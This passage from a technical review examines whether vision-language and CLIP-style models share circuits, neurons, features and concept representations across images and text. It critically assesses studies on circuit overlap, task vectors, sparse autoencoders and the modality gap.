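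The paper contrasts the small effect for images with text, where the same procedure changed the predictions drastically. That comparison is unfair because the text positions included the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. Replacing that token's late activations with early ones removes most of the computation that led to the answer. The image result is still informative, but it comes from one model and a small set of images.

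*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) also suggests that the early layers do little with images. When image tokens skipped the first six layers, several models kept over 90% of their average performance on visual tasks. Back-patching might therefore help because it replaces the output of layers that contribute little, whether or not the replacement looks more like text.

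Cho and colleagues found that back-patching also helped their models use audio when it conflicted with text, raising the share of answers that followed the audio from 35% to 46%. They attribute this to the later activations being larger, which makes the audio signal stronger relative to the text. Researchers could test this explanation in vision-language models by enlarging the early image activations without changing their direction. If that closed as much of the gap as back-patching does, similarity to text would not be the reason that back-patching works.

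### Neurons shared between two models

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares five pairs, each made up of a language model and a vision-language model, and finds that the two models shared 48% to 74.5% of the neurons active during mathematical reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons active in either model were active in both.

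Cui and colleagues could match neurons between the models in each pair only because both models came from the same language model family and kept its layout. The paper describes the pair with the lowest overlap as having different underlying language models, but it lists Llama 3 for both. The results therefore show that later training left many neurons with a similar role, but they are not evidence that vision and language models would develop the same neurons independently.

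The two studies also measured different things.

| | Image and text circuits | Shared reasoning neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | two versions of a task in one model | two models with a common origin |
| Unit | attention head or feed-forward neuron at one position | row or column of a weight matrix, at any position |
| Tasks | five short questions, each in both modalities | written word problems, and geometry problems with diagrams |
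| Selection | largest effect on the choice between two answers | removal changes the layer's output by more than a threshold |
| Overlap | 18% on average | 48–74.5% |

The selection rule alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 whether a list contains two bananas or five. Nikankin and colleagues' method gives it an importance score of zero, because its activation does not differ between the two prompts. But setting its weights to zero could change the layer's output a lot, so Cui and colleagues' method could select it. Cui and colleagues also required a neuron to pass the threshold on every problem, which favours neurons that are always active.

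The inputs differed too. Cui and colleagues gave each model a problem together with the model's own written solution, so even the vision-language model's input contained a lot of text about mathematics. Much of the overlap may come from processing that text. Nikankin and colleagues instead separated the image from the words that follow it.

To test whether the shared neurons matter, Cui and colleagues removed them. Three vision-language models then scored zero on every test, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons usually did much less damage. The researchers conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for reasoning and specific to it.

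The complete collapse is better evidence that the shared neurons are necessary than that they are specific to reasoning. One of the tests consists only of yes-or-no questions about whether objects are in an image, so even guessing should get some right. A score of zero suggests the models could no longer produce usable answers. The shared neurons may support language or basic computation more generally, like the whole feed-forward blocks that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Repeating the selection on ordinary prose would show how many of them are specific to reasoning.

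Many of the neurons seem to have some connection to mathematics. When the researchers amplified individual neurons, the words that became frequent included numbers and terms such as "cube" and "square". But the models were solving mathematics problems at the time, so many frequent words would have been mathematical anyway.

Cui and colleagues also used the shared neurons to transfer skills from language models to vision-language models. They calculated the difference between the two models' weights, simplified it, and added part of it to the vision-language model, but only at the shared neurons:

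$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{vision}}+\beta\,M(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the simplified difference, $M$ removes everything outside the shared neurons, and $\beta$ controls the size of the change. The smallest Qwen model's score on a science test rose from 52.5 to 75.1 without further training on images. Most gains were much smaller, and scores on visual mathematics problems rose by an average of two points.

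This is more useful evidence of shared function than the overlap alone, because weights improved by training on text also helped with questions about images. But the language model may have learned to reason better about any information it receives, or just to write better answers. Changing the same number of neurons outside the shared set would show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

Both findings can therefore be true. A vision-language model can keep most of the general machinery of its original language model and still use different components to tell five bananas from two in a picture than it does in a list.

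### Tracing a circuit from image to answer

Circuit overlap does not show what the components do. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the steps of the computation in Gemma-3-4B, a smaller version of one of the models above.

A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore replaced the feed-forward step in each layer with a *transcoder*, a much wider network that learns to give the same output while using only a few of its units at once. These units are called *features*. Each transcoder had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in a token's vector, but only 48 could be active for each token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a planet or a digit.

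They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones. With the attention weights fixed, a feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its effect on the later feature per unit of activation. If a feature for Mars has an activation of 2 and each unit raises the input to a later "planet" feature by 0.3, it contributes 0.6. These contributions, plus an error term for what the transcoders miss, add up to the later feature's input. Finally, people grouped similar features into a simpler diagram of the circuit.

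In one test, the model had to complete "This is the planet" after a picture of Mars. The researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth, so the visual features affected the answer.

The circuits may also explain why image and text components differ at the data positions. When the model processed a picture of "1 + 2", visual features for "3" became active in the middle layers, although the picture contained no 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the calculation visually, but they acknowledge that they could not easily distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. The visual "3" might become active after another part of the model has worked out the answer.

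Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. This fits the view that images and text are processed separately at first and together later. However, Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens in the larger Gemma-3 model were highly similar to text tokens through most of its layers. The two findings rest on different measures. Two activations can point in a similar overall direction even if few individual features respond to both images and text.

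The tracing results cover one model and a few selected examples, and people labelled the features by hand. The researchers also ran the interventions on a version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original. The study is useful for proposing how a circuit might work, but it gives little evidence of how often the model works that way.

### When the question comes before the image

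In most of these experiments, the image comes before the question. Each token in a language model can usually use information only from earlier tokens, so the question cannot affect how the model processes the image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) puts the text before the image in two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

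The question changed the image tokens in two ways. One change marked the objects the question was about. For example, after "How many shapes are red?", a simple classifier could tell from an object's image tokens whether the object was relevant to the question. The classifier did no better than chance when the text before the image only described the objects, or when there was no such text.

The researchers made a marker by averaging, over many images, the difference between an object's activations when it was relevant and when it was not. In one picture containing a green shape and a blue cross, they added the marker to the cross's activations, and the model counted two green shapes. Such interventions changed the answer in about 60% of counting tests and in nearly all tests of some other tasks. Markers made from simple coloured shapes also worked on ordinary photographs, and most markers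 worked across different kinds of question.

The other change strengthened the information about the properties that the question was about. An instruction to focus on shape or colour strengthened the information about that property for each object. When the question was about one object, the information about that object's properties became stronger in the later layers. When the researchers prevented the object's tokens from changing further, the model's confidence in the right answer fell.

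How a model processes an image therefore depends partly on when it receives the question. Repeating Nikankin and colleagues' experiment with the question before the image would show whether this order makes the image and text circuits more similar. The marker also allows a more specific test of shared function. Researchers could add the marker found in images to the word "cup" in a written list, then ask the model how many bananas the list contains. If the model counted the cup as a banana, the same signal would select what to count in both images and text.

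## Concepts and tasks shared across images and text inside multimodal models

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the components a model needs to perform a given task. Other researchers test whether a picture and a word for the same concept, such as an animal or a famous person, produce the same internal signal.

### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

Some of the earliest evidence came from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the brain, to find the source of the seizures. Researchers used the same electrodes to record single neurons. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron that fired when a patient saw photographs of the actor Halle Berry, a drawing of her, or her written name. Researchers now call such neurons *concept cells*.

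A concept cell is a clear case of shared parts, because the same cell responds to both a picture and a word. But concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that receives information other areas have already processed. The cell could be receiving the results of two very different processes, one that recognised a face and one that read a name. The researchers also had time to show each patient only about a hundred pictures, so the cell may have responded to other things they never tested.

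In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One unit in its image network responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the printed word "spider". Because all of these are images, the unit's responses show that the image network learned to recognize printed words, but not that this network shares anything with CLIP's separate text network.

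In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues connected an image encoder trained without language to a frozen, text-only transformer, and trained only a linear layer between them. Some of the transformer's feed-forward neurons turned information from the image into related words. For example, a neuron might respond to image patches that show a horse and raise the score of the word "horse". Removing these neurons changed the model's captions, so the model was using them.

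Later researchers kept the idea that a picture and a word can activate the same signal, and they still change that signal to see whether the output changes. But they have mostly moved from studying single neurons, which are often hard to interpret, to studying whole activations or directions within them.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model's middle layers produce similar activations for inputs with similar meanings, whatever their language or modality. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which the anterior temporal lobe is a hub that combines information from separate areas for vision, hearing and other senses.

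The hypothesis makes a relative claim. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, an image should be more similar to its own caption than to an unrelated one:

$$\text{sim}\big(h(\text{image}),h(\text{caption})\big)>\text{sim}\big(h(\text{image}),h(\text{other caption})\big)$$

This is a fairly low bar. Suppose a model gives these activations to two animals:

| | Photo | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (10, 1) | (−10, 1) |
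| Cat | (10, −1) | (−10, −1) |

The first number marks the modality and the second marks the animal. The dog photo is much closer to the cat photo than to either word, but it is slightly closer to the word "dog" than to "cat", so it passes the test.

Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs and captions in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. In both models, the representations of matching pairs were more similar than those of mismatched pairs, although neither model was trained directly to make them similar, as CLIP was. They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and found the vocabulary word closest to each image patch's activation. In some middle layers, this was the right colour word for just over 20% of patches. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of words, but the patches came from only four images.

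To test whether Chameleon uses this similarity, the researchers gave it images with two plain colours and replaced the activations of all the patches of one colour. In a red and blue image, they might replace the red patches' activations with the output vector for "green" minus the one for "red". They kept this replacement in place through all later layers, then asked the model to name both colours. A general bias towards saying "green" would not be enough, because the model also had to name the unchanged blue. When the replacement started at the best layer, the model got both colours right in more than 80% of 48 cases.

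This is good evidence that Chameleon's later layers can use a word's vector in place of an image patch, but weaker evidence that they normally receive similar vectors from image patches. The replacement was almost the same as writing "green" into half of the image, an objection Wu and colleagues discuss. Even without an intervention, Chameleon could not answer harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colours, so the researchers could not test whether it reasons with the new colour.

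In a similar experiment that required a little more reasoning, the researchers played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN, a model for audio and text, and asked it whether each animal was a mammal. When the animal was a mammal, they subtracted the vector for its name from the model's activations and added the vector for a non-mammal's name, which made the answer "no" more likely. They never inserted the word "no", so the model must have used something it had learned about the non-mammal.

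### Tasks learned from text and applied to images

Language models can work out a task from a few examples. After "Greece: Athens" and "Italy: Rome", a model will usually complete "France:" with "Paris", although nobody has told it to name capitals. Earlier studies of text models found that a single activation, called a *task vector*, can carry most of this information. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task vector from text also works on images:

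1. They gave a model five written examples of a task.
2. They recorded the activation at the token just before the last answer, in one chosen layer.
3. They gave the model an image, such as a flag, with no indication of what to do with it.
4. They overwrote the activation at the matching position and layer with the recorded one, and checked the first token of the answer.

The six tasks were to name a country's capital or currency from its flag, an animal's scientific name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. Each had 100 test items. The table gives average accuracy.

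| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from text | Image examples in the prompt | Task vector from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

LLaVA-1.5 cannot learn from several example images, so it has no scores in the last two columns. With no examples and no task vector, all three models scored 1% or less. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

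The task vector therefore carries usable information about the task from text to images. Its large advantage over ordinary text examples is partly due to the models handling those prompts badly, often describing the image or repeating part of the input instead of following the pattern. On three other tasks, which used everyday photographs and long written descriptions, Idefics2 scored 63% with text examples in the prompt and 69% with the task vector.

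The text vector's advantage over image examples also depends on a single task. Idefics2 named young animals correctly 62% of the time with the text vector but 12% with image examples. On the other five tasks, the two methods averaged 48% and 49%. LLaVA-1.5's vector did no better than always giving the most common answer on young animals or flavours.

Transfer from images to text was weaker. When Idefics2 answered written questions, task vectors from text examples gave 65% accuracy, while those from image examples gave 42%. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples make a noisier vector because the model has to recognise each picture before it can find the pattern. For example, if the model can't match a flag to its country, it can't identify the answer as that country's capital.

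The researchers also took task vectors from the language models that LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 were built on, before any training with images. These vectors scored 37% and 52%, slightly better than the vision-language models' own. The signal for a task such as "name the capital" must therefore come from learning text, and later training with images preserved it well enough for the model to apply it to a picture of a flag.

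This is some of the most direct evidence of a shared abstract function, but that function may be to select a task rather than carry it out. When Luo and colleagues translated Idefics2's task vectors into the nearest words, they got "headquarters" for capitals, "currency" for currencies and "species" for scientific names, from both text and image examples. The vector seems to label the task, and later layers then find the answer. Those layers could use partly different components for a flag than for a country's name, which would fit the partial overlap between circuits at the answer position.

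### Images made to match a word

In Idefics2, the task appeared only about halfway through the layers, but individual concepts may match across images and text much earlier. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 3 4B by creating images to match words.

For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the model's activation at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words to isolate what was distinctive about it. They then repeatedly adjusted a plain grey image so that the activations of its patches, minus those for plain grey, pointed in the same direction as the word's remaining activation. If the finished image looks like Jupiter, the model's directions for the word and the planet must correspond at that layer.

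A search like this can easily find patterns that look like noise but exploit a quirk of the model. To make this less likely, the researchers built each image from components at many resolutions, from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels. At each step, they randomly shifted the image and added noise. They then asked a different model, GPT-5, what the resulting image depicted.

The tests covered more than 100 concepts. At layer 1, when the question gave the category, such as "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised over half of the animals and activities, about 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. Guessing among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without the category, GPT-5 recognised about 45% of the animals, 25% of the objects and 15% of the activities, and almost nothing else. It failed to recognise famous people and nationalities even when given the category.

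Some of the images contained the written word instead of a picture, like the images of the word "spider" that activated CLIP's unit. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these, but many of the successes with objects and cities seem to be of this kind. These successes show that the model connects printed words with text tokens, which is a narrower result than connecting a picture of a city with its name.

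The results for animals are harder to explain away, and a simpler test with real photographs supports them. In Gemma's early layers, the direction for "apple" was closer to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges, and the reverse was true for "orange". Failed searches are less informative, because the search may miss a recognisable image even if one exists.

"Layer 1" is the first layer of the language model, so the image has already passed through a complete image encoder and an adapter. Gemma 3's encoder was trained on captioned images, and the adapter was trained to produce input the language model could use. Pixels and letters could therefore still be processed very differently before layer 1. However, the early match contradicts the view that the language model needs many layers to bring images and words together.

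### Features that respond to only one modality

Other methods suggest that images and text stay largely apart. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied CLIP and three similar models with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, or features, and rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of just a few of them. The researchers then gave each feature a modality score:

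$$m_k=\frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images}+\text{average activation on text}}$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.9 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.9. A score near 0.5 would indicate a shared feature, but almost all features in all four models scored close to 0 or 1.

Unstable features do not explain this. When the researchers retrained one model's autoencoder from different random starts, most of its 4,096 features changed, but the 512 most active ones, which accounted for about 99% of total activation, stayed nearly the same.

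Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many image features pointed in much the same direction as a text feature that was active for the matching captions. One such pair might be a feature for pictures of dogs and another for the word "dog". They suggest that these pairs connect the modalities, rather than concluding that the models keep meanings separate.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, attribute the split partly to the autoencoder. Many sets of features can rebuild the same vectors. In the example with two animals, one autoencoder could use a feature for dog photos, (10, 1), and another for the word "dog", (−10, 1). Another autoencoder could combine a feature for "image" or "text" with a shared feature for "dog". Both rebuild the vectors perfectly, but a sparse autoencoder favours the first set because it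 uses one feature per vector instead of two.

They therefore propose a criterion for a truly shared feature, which is that it has the same average *energy*, or squared activation, in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_k^2\mid\text{image}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[z_k^2\mid\text{text}\big]$$

To find such features, they trained the autoencoder with a small reward for using similar features on an image and its caption. The reward could make the autoencoder produce shared features that the model does not have, so they tested it on artificial data with known features. When the modalities did not share identical features, the new autoencoder did about as well as an ordinary one. When they did, it was better at recovering how the features were used (0.52 versus 0.29, where 1 is perfect), though the recovery was still far from complete.

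The researchers then applied both methods to six CLIP-style models. With the ordinary autoencoder, shared features explained less of the match between images and captions than single-modality features did in two of the models. With the new autoencoder, shared features explained 1.5 to 17 times as much as single-modality features in all six. Some of this increase is expected, because the new autoencoder's reward favours features that matching pairs share.

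Removing the single-modality features is a better test. CLIP's image and text vectors normally occupy separate regions, which is known as the *modality gap*. Removing these features nearly closed the gap, and five of the six models still matched images with captions about as well as before. The features therefore seem to record mostly the modality itself and details such as how a picture is cropped. Matching got noticeably worse in the sixth model, the smaller of OpenAI's two CLIP models. The rebuilt vectors also lacked 11–26% of the original variation, so some relevant information may have been missing before any features were removed.

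In models that generate text, part of the problem is that visual features have less consistent meanings than verbal ones. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also respond to the grass around it. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one autoencoder on both the image and text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, features scored 0.49 for having a single consistent meaning in images and 0.87 in text. When they encouraged related image patches in the same region to use the same features, the share of features with matching meanings in both modalities rose by only 4.3% at layer 5.

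*Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) measured the separation between images and text without looking for features. The study sorted the activations at each layer of two vision-language models into 8,192 neighbourhoods and counted a neighbourhood as mixed if neither modality made up 80% of it. At most 5.7% of neighbourhoods were mixed at any layer examined. But pushing activations towards the centre of a neighbourhood could change the model's output across modalities as well as within one.

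These results need not conflict with a match from the first layer. In the example with two animals, each neighbourhood contains only photos or only words because the large number that marks the modality puts photos far from words. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each modality before comparing them. In the example, this removes the 10 and −10, so the dog photo and the word "dog" both become (0, 1). Images and text can therefore be far apart even when their concepts are arranged in the same directions.

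### Concepts missing from the paired training data

If images and words have matching arrangements, a model that learns to connect some of them should be able to connect others. A vision-language model that has learned which image features go with "horse" and "stripes" might recognise a zebra without having seen one with a caption. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* that current models cannot do this, and that no linear map can align their vision and language representations.

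A later paper by the same researchers, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), describes the experiments in detail. They took an image network and a language model that had each already learned certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, and trained the connection between the two on captioned images from which they had removed every example of those concepts.

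| Model | Recognised the concepts after training without them | After training on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches images with text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

LLaVA normally uses CLIP as its image encoder. The researchers replaced CLIP with a network trained only to classify images, so that the removed concepts could not enter the model through the captions CLIP was trained on.

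This is strong evidence that the connection extends poorly to new concepts, but the scoring overstates the failure. The models that write text had to name the concept, so when LLaVA described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, it counted as a failure even though the model had clearly received a lot of information about the picture. This fits Murphy and Brostow's finding that separate image and language models agreed much better on broad kinds of object than on finer distinctions.

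The claim about linear maps depends on a theorem. Let $v_i$ be the vector for concept $i$ in one model and $w_i$ the vector for the same concept in another. A linear map that converts every $v_i$ into $w_i$ exists exactly when, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

Any combination of vectors that gives zero in the starting model must also give zero in the other. Analogies are a special case. If France minus Paris equals the UK minus London in the starting model, the same must hold in the other.

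Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts that appear in 15,455 analogies. Text models placed the right answer to an analogy among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, while image models did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that no linear map between text and image models can preserve the concepts.

But the theorem has a direction. Suppose that the vectors are as follows:

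| | Paris | France | London | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Images | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 5) |

The analogy holds in the text but not in the images. No linear map can convert the text values into the image vectors, because the UK's value is four times that of Paris and would have to become (4, 0). But dropping the last number of each image vector converts all the images into text. Analogies that exist only in text therefore rule out a linear map from text to images, while the adapter in a vision-language model maps images to text. The paper also argues that a caption saying "green" loses the exact shade, but this doesn't affect the adapter either, because it starts from the image and already has the shade.

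The paper also compares the similarity between two images with the similarity between their captions. Two city photographs had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building at night, had a similarity of only 0.44. Across a large set of photographs, the typical mismatch between an image model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models, while the mismatch between two image models was 1.3 times that baseline. However, each same-modality pair consisted of two sizes of one model. DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, both image models, had a mismatch of 10.9, so the measure depends heavily on how each model scales its similarities. Different similarities also rule out only a rotation between the models' representations, and another linear map could still relate them.

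The failures with removed concepts are better evidence than the theorem because they test the direction that matters in practice. Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose encoders shared more neighbours with the language model did better on four sets of questions that vision-language models often get wrong, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. The number of shared neighbours had almost no relation to performance on two sets that mainly require reasoning. This suggests that misalignment contributes to some errors, but the researchers have not shown that improving the alignment fixes them.

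The task vectors succeeded where these models failed because Idefics2 had already learned from paired data to link flags with countries. A task learned from text could therefore apply to the country linked to a flag.

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model whose training to avoid harmful content used only text could still generate unsafe images. What the model learned about harmful concepts from text did not fully control how it depicted them in images.

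### Resemblance between multimodal models

Vision-language models that generate text differ in where images and words come together. In Kachko and colleagues' study, the share of mixed neighbourhoods followed opposite courses in two models:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.7% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The design of the models probably explains much of this. LLaVA receives the image once, at the input, while Qwen3-VL also adds visual information to several of its early layers. Wybitul and colleagues also found that the images they created in Gemma's layers 15 and 20 were hardly ever recognisable, and that both "apple" and "orange" were closer to random noise than to any fruit. This did not happen in InternVL 3 8B.

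CLIP-type models resemble one another much more closely. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared independently trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families. They subtracted each model's average vectors and fitted a rotation that converts one model's image vectors into another's. The same rotation also brought the models' text vectors much closer together, although the researchers had fitted it using only images. Classifying images from the converted vectors was about as accurate as using the second model's own vectors, and a rotation fitted on one set of images worked on others.

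The modality gap makes this more surprising, because a map that fits all the images could still send the texts anywhere. It happens because training fixes the angles between images and texts. Suppose one model places two images at 0 and 90 degrees and a caption at 30 degrees, and a second model places the same images at 90 and 180 degrees. If the caption keeps the same angles to both images, it must be at 120 degrees, so the quarter turn that converts the images also converts the caption.

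Two models should have the same angles if they learn from the same pairs. Like the idealised learners in Huh and colleagues' argument, these models learn scores that depend on how much more often an image and a text occur together than by chance. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues extend the argument to different training sets, if each is a filtered version of one underlying source:

$$p_a(x,y)\propto u_a(x)\,v_a(y)\,p(x,y)$$

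Here $p(x,y)$ is how often image $x$ and text $y$ occur together in the source, and $p_a(x,y)$ is how often they do in training set $a$. The filter $u_a$ might remove blurred images, and $v_a$ might remove text in other languages. If each filter depends only on its own modality, the ideal scores change only by a constant.

Real training sets can break this condition. One comparison was between OpenAI's CLIP and a version trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. LAION's developers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text did not seem to match, so their filter depended on both modalities jointly. The two models were therefore also not completely independent, and the later one may resemble OpenAI's partly because OpenAI's was used to select its training data.
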